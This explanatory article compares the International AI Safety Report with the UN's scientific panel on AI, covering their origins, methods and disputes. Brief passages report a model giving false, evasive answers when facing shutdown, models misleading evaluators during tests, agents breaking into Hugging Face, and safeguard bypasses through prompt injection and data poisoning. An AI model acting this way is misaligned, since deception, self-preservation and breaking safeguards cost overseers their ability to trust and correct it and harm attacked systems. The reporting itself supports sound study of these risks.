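# Independent international scientific assessments of general-purpose AI risks

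## What international AI risk assessments are and how they began

In an international AI risk assessment, experts from many countries review the research on what AI systems can do, what harm they may cause and how to limit that harm. Governments commission these assessments and are their main readers. There are now two series. The older one is the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), published since 2024 and chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. The newer one comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), a group of 40 experts whom the UN General Assembly appointed in February 2026. Bengio also co-chairs the UN Panel, with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa.

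The Safety Report covers only general-purpose AI, which its second full edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. A chatbot that drafts letters, writes computer code and answers chemistry questions fits the definition. AlphaFold does not, because its developers built it for one task, predicting the structures of proteins. The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), explained the restriction by the speed at which general-purpose AI had advanced. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), added that researchers had studied and understood its risks less than those of other AI.

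The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a wider remit, which covers the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military domain, according to its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The Panel's first report therefore includes AlphaFold, which the Panel's members credit with predicting more than 200 million protein structures, as quoted in The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI*.

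### How a synthesis differs from the material it draws on

Both series are evidence syntheses, which means they assess existing research and involve no new experiments. The first full Safety Report (Bengio et al.) reviews the literature on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings, and what techniques exist to reduce them. The sources for both series include model evaluations, companies' safety reports and expert surveys, and readers sometimes mistake a synthesis for one of these.

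A model evaluation tests particular AI models and usually produces a score. For example, Humanity's Last Exam has over 2,500 very hard questions, written by experts in more than 100 subjects. The best models answered about 26% correctly in August 2025, up from less than 5% for models from early 2024. Such a score is hard to interpret alone, so researchers writing a synthesis compare it with other findings. In the First Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, published that October, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) did this for SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. The best models' success rate on it had risen from almost nothing at the start of 2024 to over 60%. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues also cited an analysis in which models reproduced up to 35% of the benchmark's problem text word for word, compared with 18% for similar tasks from other coding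 benchmarks, a sign that the models had seen the problems in training. They also cited a test designed to limit this leakage, on which the top model, working without external tools, solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones. They concluded that coding ability had advanced fast, but that the headline score was a poor measure of how much.

In a safety report, a company describes the tests it ran on its own model before release, what it found, and which protections it added. The developer has access that outsiders lack, but it also picks the tests and has a product to sell. A Frontier AI Safety Framework describes the tests and protections a company intends to use as its models become more capable. According to the Second Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), at least 12 companies had such a framework by November 2025.

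Synthesizing such sources does not remove their weaknesses. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object that the UN Panel's members warn that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but then rely on benchmark scores and forecasts from developers and people close to them. The objection is fair, and it also applies to the Safety Report. For instance, the Second Key Update's figures on how often attackers get past safeguards come from AI developers.

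An expert survey records what specialists believe, often about events that nobody can yet measure. Bengio and colleagues drew on new work by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects forecasts, to make the scenarios in the 2026 edition more specific. Such judgements are one of several inputs to a synthesis, and the writers still have to decide how far to trust them.

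### The evidence dilemma

AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence on their risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma and say their work aims to help policymakers through it.

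The Second Key Update, by Bengio and colleagues, describes how three AI companies responded to the risk of biological weapons in 2025. Before releasing new models, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tested whether someone could misuse them to help create such weapons. The companies were particularly concerned about novices, and from their results they could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help. This is a much weaker finding than that the models would do so. The companies still released the models, but added stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring, which they described as precautions.

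Waiting for conclusive evidence was risky, because that evidence would be a successful attack. Acting early also had drawbacks. In the same update, Bengio and colleagues describe a trade-off between safety and usefulness: developers who limit what a model can do may also limit what honest customers can do with it. It was also unclear how well safeguards work. In developers' tests of prompt injection, which uses specially written text to get round a model's safeguards, attackers with ten tries succeeded about half the time. That result is not specific to biological safeguards, but it is a reason to doubt safeguards in general. The companies therefore acted without knowing whether the danger was real or whether their safeguards would work. They also made the choice themselves, as most measures for managing AI risk were still voluntary when the 2026 edition came out, and only a few jurisdictions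 had begun to turn some of them into law.

The UN Panel has adopted both the problem and the phrase, but its wording is more one-sided. On its web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, the Panel warns that governing AI well takes scientific evidence, and that this evidence may become clear only after the chance to use it has passed. That summary omits the danger of acting too soon, which the Safety Report gives equal weight. A reader could take it as encouragement to act earlier, even though the Panel's mandate bars it from prescribing policy.

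### From Bletchley to the UN Panel

The Safety Report began at the AI Safety Summit, which the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The countries present agreed to support a report on the state of the science. The UK government supplied a secretariat, alongside staff from Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal, and agreed that the scientists should have complete independence. Governments and international organisations nominate an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU as the nominating parties for that edition. The United States had a nominee in 2024 and 2025 but is not on the 2026 list.

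The mandate from Bletchley left the assessment's scope open to debate. In the declaration that followed the summit, governments stressed the particular risks at the "frontier" of AI, including misuse, problems of control and cybersecurity, but they also recognised wider effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. The first full edition covered much of this. For the second, Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright to concentrate on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They said they wanted to complement broader assessments, including the UN Panel's.

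Each edition came out in time for an international summit: Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025, and India in February 2026. Work on the first full edition stopped on 5 December 2024. Before it was published in January 2025, OpenAI released early test results in which its new model, o3, beat every earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning. Bengio added a note at the front saying that o3 had achieved a result on one abstract reasoning test that he had thought out of reach until recently. Later in 2025, he and his colleagues began to issue Key Updates, short reports between editions, because the field was moving too fast for a single annual publication.

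The UN Panel, by contrast, began with a proposal from a High-Level Advisory Body that the UN had set up earlier. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, UN member states committed to creating a scientific panel on AI, and the General Assembly established it by a resolution of 26 August 2025. When the members first met, in March 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres described their task as scientific and the Advisory Body's work as policy-oriented. The United Nations published his remarks as *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. The members had about four months to prepare a report for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. They called this report preliminary. A fuller one will follow in 2027, according to the Reuters article *UN report sees enormous potential benefits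 and big risks from AI*, published in The Standard.

The Panel can issue thematic briefs on single subjects between its annual reports. It published the first on 21 September 2026, about an incident that summer in which AI agents (systems that plan and act towards a goal with little human oversight) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was evaluating the agents at the time.

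The table below lists both series up to early October 2026. The exact date of the second Safety Report comes from Singer and Munga's Carnegie Endowment for International Peace page, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The exact date of the Second Key Update comes from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025).

| Date | Publication | Authorship | Length or form |
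|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Safety Report, interim edition | 75 experts, chair Yoshua Bengio | 90 pages before the references |
| January 2025 | Safety Report, first full edition | 96 experts, chair Bengio | 229 pages before the references |
| October 2025 | First Key Update, on capabilities and their implications for risk | Bengio, two lead writers and a writing group of 16 | Short report |
| 25 November 2025 | Second Key Update, on technical safeguards and risk management | Bengio, two lead writers and a writing group of 11 | Short report |
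| 3 February 2026 | Safety Report, second full edition | Over 100 experts, chair Bengio | 156 pages before the references |
| 1 July 2026 | UN Panel, preliminary report | 40 members, co-chairs Bengio and Maria Ressa | Full report with a separate executive summary |
| 21 September 2026 | UN Panel, first thematic brief, on AI agents and loss of control | The same 40 members | Brief, in an advance unedited version |

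The Safety Report's expert totals include government nominees and senior advisers who commented on drafts, so they are not comparable to the UN Panel's 40, which counts only Panel members. A little over 30 people wrote the 2026 edition of the Safety Report. The second Safety Report is about a third shorter than the first, probably in part because its scope is narrower.

### Where views part

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the difficulty that every such body faces. Governments need assessments that take account of political realities, but scientists need freedom from political influence to be believed. People who agree on both points still disagree about how to build the institution.

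The assessments differ in who writes them. An independent team under a chair writes the Safety Report, with government nominees as advisers, while governments appointed the members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, which Tucker and colleagues consider that body's most serious independence problem. In July 2026, they complained that nobody could tell whether the UN Panel would face similar filtering. The Panel stated in September that its findings are not subject to UN review or approval. That answers part of the complaint, but Tucker and colleagues also wanted to know whether the Panel sets its own agenda.

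The scope of these assessments is disputed. A report on frontier risks can go deeper, but the UN Panel's seven domains include subjects such as agriculture, child safety and culture that the Safety Report omits or barely covers. How the assessments should express doubt is also disputed. The interim Safety Report of 2024 had a section headed "Differing views". The UN Panel noted in its preliminary report that no member endorses every point, and Tucker and colleagues object that this obscures disagreements that the Panel's mandate requires it to document.

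Neither series recommends specific policies. The UN's High-Level Advisory Body did, and one of its recommendations was to create the UN Panel.

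## The case for a focused report by an independent writing team

The Safety Report is based on the view that scientists should write the assessment and governments should only comment on it. Bengio and the UK government settled this before the first edition. Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the Chair has the final say over the scope, the choice of writers and the wording.

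The main benefit is speed. The interim edition came out in May 2024, less than four months after the UK government published the rules. The 2026 edition includes evidence published up to the end of November 2025 and was published on 3 February. If about 30 governments had needed to agree on the wording, they would have had to do so within those two months, or the evidence would have been older on publication. The UN Panel's preliminary report also supports this argument, since it took four months and did not need government approval either.

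A chair who picks the writers can choose them for what they know, without reserving places for each country or region. Under the rules, the writers should still have a range of views and backgrounds. They may also use high-quality studies that have not yet passed peer review, because waiting for journals to publish them would leave out much of the newest work.

Independent writers can also report findings that governments or companies would rather leave out, and they do not have to hide their disagreements behind wording that everyone can accept. In the 2025 edition, Bengio and the other contributors said that they still disagreed on several questions, "minor and major".

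How the team made the 2026 edition is a better guide to its quality than Bengio's judgment of his own work, which he calls the most rigorous assessment of AI capabilities and risks available.

### How the team made the 2026 edition

Planning ran from February to July 2025. Bengio had two advisers for this phase, Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann, who had led the work on the previous edition. After consulting widely, he narrowed the scope to emerging risks.

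Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl of Inria, the French national institute for computer science, led the writing, with three chapter leads, four core writers and a writing group of 24 under them. Most came from universities and research institutes, and some had produced evidence that the edition draws on. For example, Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute co-wrote one of the four benchmarks in the edition's chart of AI's cyber abilities. Such involvement in the research is an advantage of choosing specialists, but it also means some writers help to assess their own work.

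Outside specialists read the early drafts. The acknowledgements list about 70 informal reviewers, including the labour economist David Autor and Kobi Hackenburg, whose experiments on AI persuasion the edition cites. The writers then put together a consolidated draft and sent it to a much wider group:

- the Expert Advisory Panel
- 24 Senior Advisers, among them the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton
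- 18 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which thus commented on an assessment of their own products
- about 30 civil society organisations, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation.

The government nominees have varied professional backgrounds. On the UK government's July 2025 list of panel members, China's nominee is Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Japan's is Sony's chief technology officer, and France's is a civil servant.

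Reviewers often disagree, and the 2024 rules set out how to handle this. The Chair leads at least two meetings of the Expert Advisory Panel during the writing of each report. The Chair and the secretariat try to bring the members to a consensus, and if they can't, the Chair decides. The members then see a near-final version, and any who still object can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. A government's nominee can therefore record an objection but cannot force the removal of text.

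The UK government wrote these rules for the first report but still had them on its web page about the panel and procedures in July 2025, when work on the second edition was under way. In that edition, Bengio and colleagues say that discretion over content is shared. The writers, chapter leads, lead writers and Chair all consider the comments, and the Chair keeps ultimate responsibility.

When it announced the rules, the UK government said they followed good practice at bodies such as the climate panel, but the rules leave out that panel's line-by-line approval. According to the UK government (2025), the Chair and the Expert Advisory Panel agreed the procedures together, so the nominees accepted this limit on their own power.

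### Three classes of risk

The writers sort risks by how the harm comes about. In malicious use, someone deliberately uses AI to cause harm. The 2026 edition's four sections on malicious use cover crimes committed with AI-generated content (such as fraud and fake intimate images), attempts to manipulate people, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.

Malfunctions are failures of the AI system itself. They range from everyday errors, such as invented facts and faulty code, to loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of 2025 lacked the abilities to pose a risk of loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously.

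Systemic risks come from the wide use of AI across society and the economy, even if nobody misuses it and it works as intended. The edition covers effects on jobs and on human autonomy, for example when people trust an AI tool's output without checking it. The EU's AI Act instead uses the term for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose AI models. An AI-assisted biological attack could thus involve a systemic risk under EU law, but the Safety Report classifies it as malicious use.

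Sorting risks by cause helps because different causes need different responses. A company can block a fraudster's account, but there is no account to block if a whole profession loses work. The classes overlap, though. The section on manipulation falls under malicious use, but it includes a test in which researchers told Claude Opus 3, an Anthropic model, to defend its goal at all costs, then showed it messages suggesting that it would soon be shut down and replaced. When apparent managers asked what had happened, the model gave evasive and false answers. This example would fit equally well under loss of control, since no criminal was using the model to deceive anyone.

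### How a section is built: cyberattacks

The sections on risks follow a common plan. The one on cyberattacks is seven pages long and opens with a box of key information. In it, Bengio and colleagues judge that there is strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored attackers use AI, but that it is uncertain whether AI has made attacks larger or more severe overall.

The writers then define their subject by dividing a cyberattack into stages. Attackers choose a target, look for a weakness in its software, write code to exploit it, and keep their access long enough to steal data or do damage. This lets the writers ask how much AI helps at each stage, which is easier to answer than whether AI can carry out cyberattacks.

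AI helps most with finding weaknesses and writing code. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, one AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities the organisers had put into real software, as well as some they had not planned. But performance is uneven. Another system finished in the top 3% of a high-school-level competition and then solved no problems in a professional one. Tests that let a model read a program's source code are also weak evidence of how well it can attack systems whose code is hidden.

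Evidence from real attacks is harder to obtain. In November 2025, an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models for 80–90% of the work in an intrusion, with people involved only in critical decisions. The writers knew of no real attack that AI had carried out alone from start to finish. They attributed this to AI systems running irrelevant commands, losing track of what they had done, and failing to recover from simple errors without human help.

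The writers also compare trends in cybercrime with the evidence that criminals use AI. They consider it very likely that AI has contributed to the rise in deepfakes and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money), since several sources document its use. They are more cautious about the theft of data and passwords. One of their sources counted 87% more ransomware attacks on industrial organisations than in the year before. An author who wanted to alarm readers could have attributed this increase to AI, but the writers judge that AI's part in this kind of crime was limited and that other causes probably mattered more.

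A short part on changes since the last edition follows the evidence. AI systems had become better at finding vulnerabilities, and developers were reporting more attempts by attackers to use their models.

The writers also point to gaps in the evidence. Leakage of test questions into training data inflates scores, but testers may also underestimate a model by failing to draw out everything it can do. Outside researchers have reportedly got stronger cyber performance from some models than pre-release tests had found. Reports of attacks rarely show whether AI caused an increase or whether defenders had become better at noticing attacks.

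The part on mitigations describes how developers block the accounts of known attackers and run classifiers, programs that flag requests for things like malware. Attackers can avoid both measures by downloading an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, and running it on their own computers. Defenders also lack standard ways to check the quality of AI security tools, so organisations that need reliability are slow to adopt them, while attackers can use whatever works.

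The last part describes the challenge for policymakers. A tool that finds weaknesses in software helps whoever uses it first, so broad restrictions could hurt defenders more than attackers. The writers tell policymakers to strike a careful balance between helping defenders and hindering attackers, but they don't say where that balance lies.

This account is compact and mostly careful, though its many reviewers did not catch everything. According to the opening box, the 77% result placed the AI agent in the top 5% of over 400 teams, most of them human. The main text doesn't include this ranking and describes a final in which the competitors used AI systems, so the box may combine two different contests.

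The section is also less frank than the design allows. In their account of the November intrusion, the writers name neither the developer nor any country. Bengio discussed what appears to be the same case in *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview that the news site Transformer published on the day of the launch. In the interview, the tool is Anthropic's Claude Code and the alleged attacker is a Chinese state-sponsored group. The writers may simply not have wanted to repeat an allegation they could not check. China has a nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel, but that does not mean the nominee asked for the omission.

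### Why the team added Key Updates

The team introduced the Key Updates to address the limits of an annual report. The first appeared on 15 October 2025, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), and the second followed six weeks later.

The First Key Update covered new AI capabilities and what they meant for risk. It attributed the biggest recent gains less to larger models than to further training after the initial stage. Developers rewarded models for correct answers and let them work through a problem in steps before replying. Several models then solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Within a year, the software tasks that the best models could complete half the time grew from ones that would take a person 18 minutes to ones that would take over two hours.

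The writers also qualified these results. In one study they cited, such models' performance fell by up to 65% when researchers rephrased the questions. They reported that many programmers used AI, but that overall employment and wages had hardly changed. In a few laboratory studies, models recognised that they were being tested and misled evaluators about their abilities or aims. The writers warned that it was unclear how far this would carry over to real use.

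The Second Key Update covered what developers and governments were doing to manage the risks. Its main subject is defence-in-depth, the practice of combining several imperfect safeguards so that one may stop what another misses. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, add filters to the product, and monitor how people use it after release. The update describes progress at each stage, but also ways to get round the safeguards. An attacker who inserts as few as 250 malicious documents into a model's training data can make it misbehave in response to particular prompts. In a study that invited the public to attack AI models, participants found over 60,000 successful prompt injections. Simple editing can remove the watermarks that identify AI-generated content.

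Both updates came out in the four months before the 2026 edition, and much of their content reappears in it. They gave governments early access to findings that were already due to appear, which is useful but different from responding to an unexpected event. The finding that AI had not carried out a real attack on its own was soon outdated by the Hugging Face break-in of summer 2026. As of early October, the Safety Report's team had not published a Key Update on that incident, though the UN Panel had issued its thematic brief.

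### Which governments back the series

According to the press release for the Second Key Update, over 30 countries and international organisations back the Safety Report. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026) specifies that the backing comes from an Expert Advisory Panel with nominees from those countries and organisations. A government does not endorse the findings by nominating a panel member. Bengio and colleagues state in a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair or of any supporting government.

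After publication, the nominees' role is to share and promote the findings in their own countries. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, for instance, presents the 2026 edition on its website and names the country's nominee, Liming Zhu of the national science agency. The UK has agreed with the other countries to provide the series' secretariat until they settle on a long-term international one.

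The United States took part until shortly before the 2026 edition. Its nominee for the 2025 edition was Saif M. Khan of the Department of Commerce. In July 2025 the UK government's list named Abby Warren, a lawyer at the same department. Both Key Updates that autumn listed 30 countries on the panel, one more than the 2026 edition lists.

Bengio confirmed that the US government had declined to back the edition, and said it had given feedback on earlier versions. The Department of Commerce did not respond when a journalist asked about the decision, so it is unclear whether American officials objected to something in the text or were avoiding international commitments. The United States had left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement that January.

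The withdrawal probably did little harm to the science. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton, Berkeley and other American universities helped write the edition, and the largest American developers reviewed it. It did political damage, because most leading AI companies are American. Bengio said that the more countries agree on the evidence, the better.

### A text that binds no government

The design's main weakness is that no government approves the Safety Report, so none is committed to it, and a government can leave without giving a reason. Even the British and Indian ministers who praised the work in forewords to the 2026 edition did not commit to acting on any particular finding.

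One remedy is to give a council some power over the text. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed this for the UN Panel, in order to win political support. An Advisory Council could amend the wording, with a two-thirds majority for each change. It would also approve the final report, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds vote.

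Defenders of the Safety Report can answer that it is meant to give governments the same evidence, and that governments can act on that evidence without having approved it. In the interview with Transformer, Bengio said that AI was advancing much faster than people's ability to manage its risks, and that it was now up to policymakers to respond. He did not expect treaties from the summit in India, but he argued that countries can coordinate informally and that such meetings help them do so.

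Defenders can also cite the American case. If every government had needed to approve the text, the United States could have delayed the 2026 edition or had findings removed. Instead, the edition came out in time for the summit and lost only one name from its list. A two-thirds rule would also have stopped a single country from blocking it, but would have let a large enough group rewrite a finding against the scientists' judgement.

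The defenders' case is weaker on what happens after publication. Informal coordination works only among governments that want to take part, and the government with the most influence over the leading developers had just declined to endorse the evidence.

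## The case for a universal panel under the United Nations

Twenty-nine countries nominated someone to comment on drafts of the 2026 Safety Report, which left more than 160 of the UN's 193 member states without a nominee. The case for the UN Panel begins with those states, because their governments still have to decide whether to use AI in hospitals, schools and tax offices, and most of them cannot test the systems themselves.

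Few countries build the leading models. According to the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China produced 35, and those in the rest of the world produced 13. Private firms produced 91% of the total. These firms also design most of the safety tests, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. The Panel's members conclude that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. They also cite a UN Conference on Trade and Development count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the main international discussions on governing AI.

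A government in this position has to rely on someone else's assessment. It has good reason to be wary of one written by the developers, and it may not trust one it had no part in. It has less reason to dismiss the findings as another country's agenda if the authors come from every region and every member state could nominate candidates and vote on the result.

Experts from many regions may also notice problems that others miss. The Panel's members give the example of Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" in that language, and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides. Models also produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English, and safeguards designed elsewhere may not detect a scam that uses East African mobile money. A team that tests models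 mainly in English would be unlikely to find these problems.

Supporters of a universal panel also want it to weigh benefits, because a health minister who reads only about risks cannot tell what patients would lose if the country kept a system out. AI has helped to screen over 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness. The members stress that this saved patients' sight because a care network already existed to treat them. They also describe a trial with nearly 1,000 secondary school students in Türkiye that showed both a benefit and a risk. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better during practice than students without AI, and students whose AI tutor gave only guided hints did 127% better. In a later test, the students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed.

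### What resolution 79/325 set up

The Panel's rules are in UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Panel assesses existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military domain. It must give governments one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, and it may add thematic briefs when it thinks they are necessary.

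The 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, so they do not represent their governments or employers. They elect up to three vice-chairs and two co-chairs, and one co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. They may form working groups and consult outside experts informally. Up to twice a year, the co-chairs report on the panel's work to the General Assembly and hear governments' views.

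Governments share the selection with the Secretary-General. He publishes an open call with criteria, considers member states' nominees alongside other candidates, and recommends 40 people for the General Assembly to appoint. He must balance expertise, region and gender. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, UN staff cannot serve, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. More than 2,600 people were candidates for the first Panel, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed them.

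The 40 members come from 37 countries. The United States, China and Germany have two each, and eight members are from African countries. Most are AI specialists. The two Americans, for example, are Vipin Kumar, who works on data mining and high-performance computing, and Martha Palmer, a linguist who studies how computers can capture the meaning of sentences.

During the negotiations, governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over the Panel. The developing countries, which most wanted a universal panel, were also more willing to give governments influence over it. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for them, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that they wanted a loose channel for governments to guide the Panel's administration and a larger part in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any such channel. The resolution creates no body of governments above the Panel,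 but it doesn't specify who should write the Panel's working rules. Oweke writes that it is vague because governments could not agree on anything more detailed.

The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days at which the Panel presents its report. The meeting alternates between Geneva and New York and is open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society. Its subjects include the safety of AI systems, human rights, open-source models and help for countries that lack computing power or skills. Two co-chairs, again one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary of the discussions, which is the Dialogue's formal product.

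### The vote and the American objection

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution in August 2025 without a vote. The EU's speaker welcomed the consensus as a sign that the UN was still relevant to fast-moving technology, according to the UN's account of the meeting, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The United States forced a vote that day on another text, about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, but let the AI resolution pass without one.

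By February 2026 the United States had hardened its position. On 12 February it asked the Assembly for a recorded vote on the Secretary-General's list of members. The vote was 117 to two, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia. The other 72 member states did not vote.

According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American representative spoke "with sovereignty in mind" and objected strongly to the Panel "as currently constituted". She called both the Panel and the Global Dialogue a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence. She said the UN should keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to regulate or stifle technologies that will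 decide economic and strategic competition this century.

The Associated Press identified the speaker as Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, and reported that she also said AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. She said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence to impose "controlled surveillance societies". She also said the UN had chosen the panel's members in a "non-transparent" way. The United States, she said, intended to speed up innovation at home and work with like-minded countries.

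The charge of overreach is weak against the Panel, which can describe research but cannot regulate anything. It is stronger against the Dialogue, because the co-chairs of the second Dialogue must consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI.

The preliminary report shows little sign of authoritarian influence, though the fear of it is reasonable. Its authors include citizens of China, Russia and Iran, and they still warn that AI lets governments monitor whole populations. They also cite a study across 37 countries in which language models rated countries more favourably where the state controlled the media more tightly. A government that wanted to protect its own surveillance or censorship would have had reason to remove both points.

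The complaint about selection is harder to answer. The criteria were public, but the Secretary-General chose one list from 2,600 candidates and the Assembly voted on it as a whole. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to its Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, because of his links to Russian state institutions. It could not vote against him alone, so it abstained.

The Panel's supporters also expressed different hopes for it at the vote. According to the United Nations, China wanted the Panel to treat capacity-building, or helping countries develop their own skills and infrastructure, as a core issue. The EU and 15 other countries stressed scientific excellence and independence. The United Kingdom, which supplies the Safety Report's secretariat, asked the Panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

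### Three months of work

The Panel had little time to settle any of this. By its own count, it worked on the preliminary report for three months, starting from its first meeting in March. The members met in person once, for a three-day plenary, and held over 60 meetings online. The office that had helped review the candidates coordinated the secretariat. Three people from the UN University helped with drafting and editing, and nine rapporteurs came from UN bodies such as UNESCO and the human rights office. The drafting staff answered to the Panel on content.

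The members divided their findings into seven domains:

- the science of AI and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability.

The members had full discretion over the content. They describe the result as a "broad consensus" and do not expect any member to endorse every point. This is a sensible way for 40 people from different disciplines to finish a text in three months, but the text doesn't identify their disagreements. The Safety Report's rules let nominees record objections, so its readers have a better chance of learning what was disputed.

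The UN Panel's preliminary report also received less outside review than the Safety Report. The Panel describes its report as a foundation for wider consultation with outside experts, so most of that consultation was still to come.

### What the members found

The preliminary report is most useful on how unequally countries share in AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15%, and all other countries had 10%. The estimate includes public and private clusters but not secret ones. Earlier stages of the supply chain are just as concentrated. At several of them, one company has at least 80% of the world market. These companies include ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips; TSMC, which makes those chips; and Nvidia, which designs AI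 chips.

The members argue that a country can have plenty of access to AI and still have little influence over it. If it depends on foreign models and data centres, it may lose practical control over standards and safeguards, and a supplier could pressure it by threatening to withdraw computing power. Open-weight models reduce this dependence because a country can keep sensitive data at home and the developer cannot withdraw access. However, the developer also cannot see or stop misuse of these models.

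The findings on language support this argument. People speak over 7,000 languages, but developers train and test their models for only a small fraction of them. The members cite an estimate that more than 1,000 other languages already have the social and digital foundations AI needs, such as data, but remain unserved. Recent studies suggest that the performance gap between the dominant languages and the rest is not narrowing.

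A broad panel also has more to say about children's rights. In 11 countries of the global South, an estimated 1.2 million children have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. The Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove child abuse material from the internet, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated abuse images and videos in 2025. The members also discuss AI toys, which may affect children's emotional development and privacy. They do not favour keeping minors away from generative AI altogether, because a ban would block useful applications in education and healthcare and would do nothing for adults.

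The Panel's members acknowledge that research on AI's effects concentrates on the United States, Europe and the English language, and that economic studies favour large firms and formal jobs. Policy based on this research may not suit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live. This is a problem for the universal model because the Panel may only assess existing research. Its 40 members come from 37 countries, and a member from Uganda or Pakistan can point to studies that others have overlooked, but the Panel cannot fill gaps where no research has been done.

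### What breadth and haste cost

The UN text covers the seven domains in 18 pages, including charts and boxes. The 2026 Safety Report has seven pages on cyberattacks alone. Much of the UN text consists of bullet points that give a result and a reference but not the method, so readers cannot easily judge how much weight a finding deserves.

The haste shows in a statistic about new jobs. In the executive summary, the members write that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. In the chapter on the economy, they write that roughly 60% of employment in the United States in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940, and they cite a source only for this version. The summary changes the year and omits the country, so a finding about the United States reads as a global one. Ministers are likely to quote this figure, since it suggests that new work will replace what AI takes away.

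Other claims change between passages. In the summary, automated laboratories have increased the speed of materials discovery more than tenfold, but in the body the increase is in "data throughput". A laboratory that produces ten times as much data does not necessarily discover materials ten times as fast. In one chapter, women are the vast majority of targets in deepfake pornography, while in another, women and girls are the targets of 99% of deepfake videos in general. To support the claim that AI tools help pupils when teachers are well prepared, the members cite a 2017 study of One Laptop per Child, a programme that supplied laptops. In the disclaimer, they affirm "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "unanimous".

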